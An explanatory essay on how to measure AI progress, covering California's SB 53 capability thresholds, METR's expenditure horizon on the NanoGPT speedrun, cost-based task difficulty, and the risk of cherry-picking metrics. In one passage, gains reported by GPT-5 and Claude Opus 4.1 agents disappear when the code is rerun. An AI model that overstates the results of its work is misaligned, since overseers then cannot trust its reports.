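Once a model exists, people can test it directly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition covers only certain causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

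A named ability like this is much closer to the harm people fear than a FLOP count is. It also needs no scale with equal steps, because the policy depends only on whether a model has the ability. But a test that every model fails doesn't show how close the next model is to passing. The law allows developers to add lower tiers as a warning. Someone also has to define "expert-level", and a developer that writes its own test has an interest in the definition.

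Anthropic also has a different kind of threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards, so the pace matters whatever the models can do today. But the pace is hard to measure. METR (2026) collected several figures from Anthropic on how much Claude Mythos Preview helps with AI research, but none of them measures how fast AI is improving. Staff reported becoming about four times as productive, and the company merged eight times as many lines of code. Only four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

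Benchmark scores, the main evidence for METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, are a better fit, but they measure progress only after it has happened. Suppose a doubling must last six months to count as sustained. At 30 index points a year instead of 15, the models would gain 15 points while the company waited for confirmation, and by the five-point rule their time horizon would grow eightfold. A company that wants its safeguards ready in time therefore needs an earlier signal, even if it is less certain.

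### The price of a 1% improvement

A company choosing between hiring researchers and running AI agents wants to know which gets more done for the money. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The measure assumes that agents make quick early gains but run out of good ideas sooner than people do, a pattern researchers have usually found.

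METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their improvements had taken roughly 140 hours. Those six produced a total speed-up of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate from the code how many hours every improvement took. After METR raised these estimates to match the contributors' figures, they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

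METR then had agents built on six AI models continue from the March 2026 record, with 32 chips and up to about $10,000 each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the code again, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.3% for $3,300, the same as that money buys at the human rate. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

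According to METR, a company that spent another $3,300 on the agent wouldn't get another 1.3%, because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run would have little left to find. Much of what the agents found was small adjustments to settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only around 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

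The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 has the higher horizon. The true cost is hard to estimate. METR's figure of 1,650 hours for all contributors leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas. Early in the contest, when people were mostly borrowing known techniques, a 1% speed-up cost only about $200. The expenditure horizon therefore has the same weakness as the time horizon, since both depend on whose work is used as the standard.

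The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR tested none of the newest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5, and didn't measure people working with AI, which is how most research gets done.

If agents eventually match people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, AI would have automated the field by many definitions, including those in several companies' safety policies. Researchers could then measure an agent's ability by how many dollars it needs for each 1% improvement.

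### Is money the least bad measure?

METR prefers dollars to hours for this purpose because a company pays for chips and AI use as well as for people's time. In most of the agents' runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. Most of Opus 4.8's $3,300 paid for computing rather than labour, so converting it into 22 hours at $150 an hour would be misleading.

Lewis, who doubts that equal steps on the ECI or the time horizon are equal steps in capability, thinks economic measures may be the least bad. They avoid the question of what capability is. If customers pay twice as much for a new model, the price shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not that the model is twice as capable. The importance of economic figures is also obvious. Most people would worry if unemployment doubled, but few know whether an ECI score of 300 should worry them.

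But Lewis has reservations, because economic effects depend on much besides what AI can do. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to see. As the best time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went only from about 20% slower to about 20% faster, with many caveats. Money can also be a poor measure of what people value, and Lewis points out that nobody would judge a happy childhood by the price of the birthday presents. For a question such as whether AI threatens cybersecurity, he would look at specific figures like the number of attacks and the cost of insurance.

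Even the cost of a single task depends on what you include. Redwood Research estimates that AI models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. For a four-hour task at $150 an hour, the person costs $600 and the AI costs $18. If someone also has to spend an hour checking the AI's work, and redo the whole task in the half of cases where the AI fails, the average cost rises to $18 + $150 + $300 = $468, and the saving falls from 97% to 22%.

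Some researchers have proposed measuring a task's difficulty by its cost. People would do the task with their usual AI tools, and the measure would be the cost of the AI plus the cost of the people's time. This avoids a growing problem with timing people, since few programmers are willing to do long tasks without AI. It also works for tasks that need a team, and it counts an expert's hour as worth more than a beginner's.

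The main problem is that costs fall as AI improves. Suppose a task costs $3,000 this year and $1,000 next year. An AI that can do tasks costing up to $1,000 in both years gets the same score, even though it can now do a task it couldn't do before. The proposed remedy is to keep a separate set of tasks for each period, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. Cost would also have to predict which tasks AI fails, but the price of a job did not predict this on the SWE-Lancer benchmark.

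### One number or several?

A single headline number makes trends easy to see and promises easy to check. If a company commits to adding safeguards when the number reaches a certain value, it can't quietly switch to another measure later. But a well-known number gives developers a reason to train models to score well on it, and people read too much into it. *How to game the METR plot* calls the time horizon an excellent idea and objects mostly to the conclusions people draw from it.

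Recording several measures for each task keeps more information than recording one. The proposal to track cost lists about eight properties, including cost, human time, market value and how much help the AI needed from people. Researchers could find out which properties predict failure, and look for new ones where the predictions are wrong. The disadvantage is that a list of eight numbers is hard to grasp intuitively, whereas most people have a rough idea of how long a job takes.

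People can also pick the measure that supports the conclusion they want. Suppose a company tracks eight independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an acceleration when there is none. The chance that at least one falsely shows an acceleration is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, so anyone who wants to announce one will often find a measure to cite. When an acceleration is real, people who want to deny it can usually point to a measure that doesn't show it.

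Deciding beforehand which measure to use for each question prevents most of this. California's law partly does so. It uses training compute to determine which models it covers, revenue to determine which companies have the most duties, and capability thresholds to guide the safeguards. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if its benchmark scores are low.

A small set of measures is most useful when they fail for different reasons. A FLOP count doesn't reflect improvements in methods, developers can train for a benchmark, and costs change with wages. Three benchmarks are little more informative than one if they all consist of problems that a program can score.

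### After human hours

Some people in the field expect later measures not to use human hours at all. In an online discussion of METR's chart, one participant argued that making and timing new tasks will become exponentially harder, while the results will become less meaningful because most jobs of more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. The human times for the original tasks took several researcher-years to collect. On this view, time horizons in their present form will eventually not be worth maintaining.

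Possible replacements include records of how people use AI in real work and AI judges that estimate a task's difficulty. The same participant thought METR might be able to tell next year whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether AI's time horizon is longer than 200 hours.

Dropping human hours would end the data series that many forecasts rely on, so nobody could check those forecasts. Measuring the same models in both the old and new units for a year or two would let forecasters estimate a conversion before the old series ends.
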